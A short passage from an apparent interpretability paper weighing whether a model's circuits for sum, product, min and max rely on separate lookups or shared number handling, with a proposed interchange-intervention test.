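The **separate lookups** hypothesis predicts little overlap after subtraction, and circuits that fail on held-out inputs even though copying works. Sum and product partly fit this prediction. Their circuits work on new pairs, which counts against a table with separate neurons for each pair, but they fail on a new range of answers, as we would expect from narrow range rules. Sum and product could use both separate lookups and shared number handling, since the two are compatible.

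The results for min and max would not rule out that the shared neurons calculate the smaller and larger numbers in parallel, like the nodes in small models that produced several answers at once, instead of making one comparison that serves both operations. Interchange interventions on these neurons between min and max prompts could help distinguish these possibilities.
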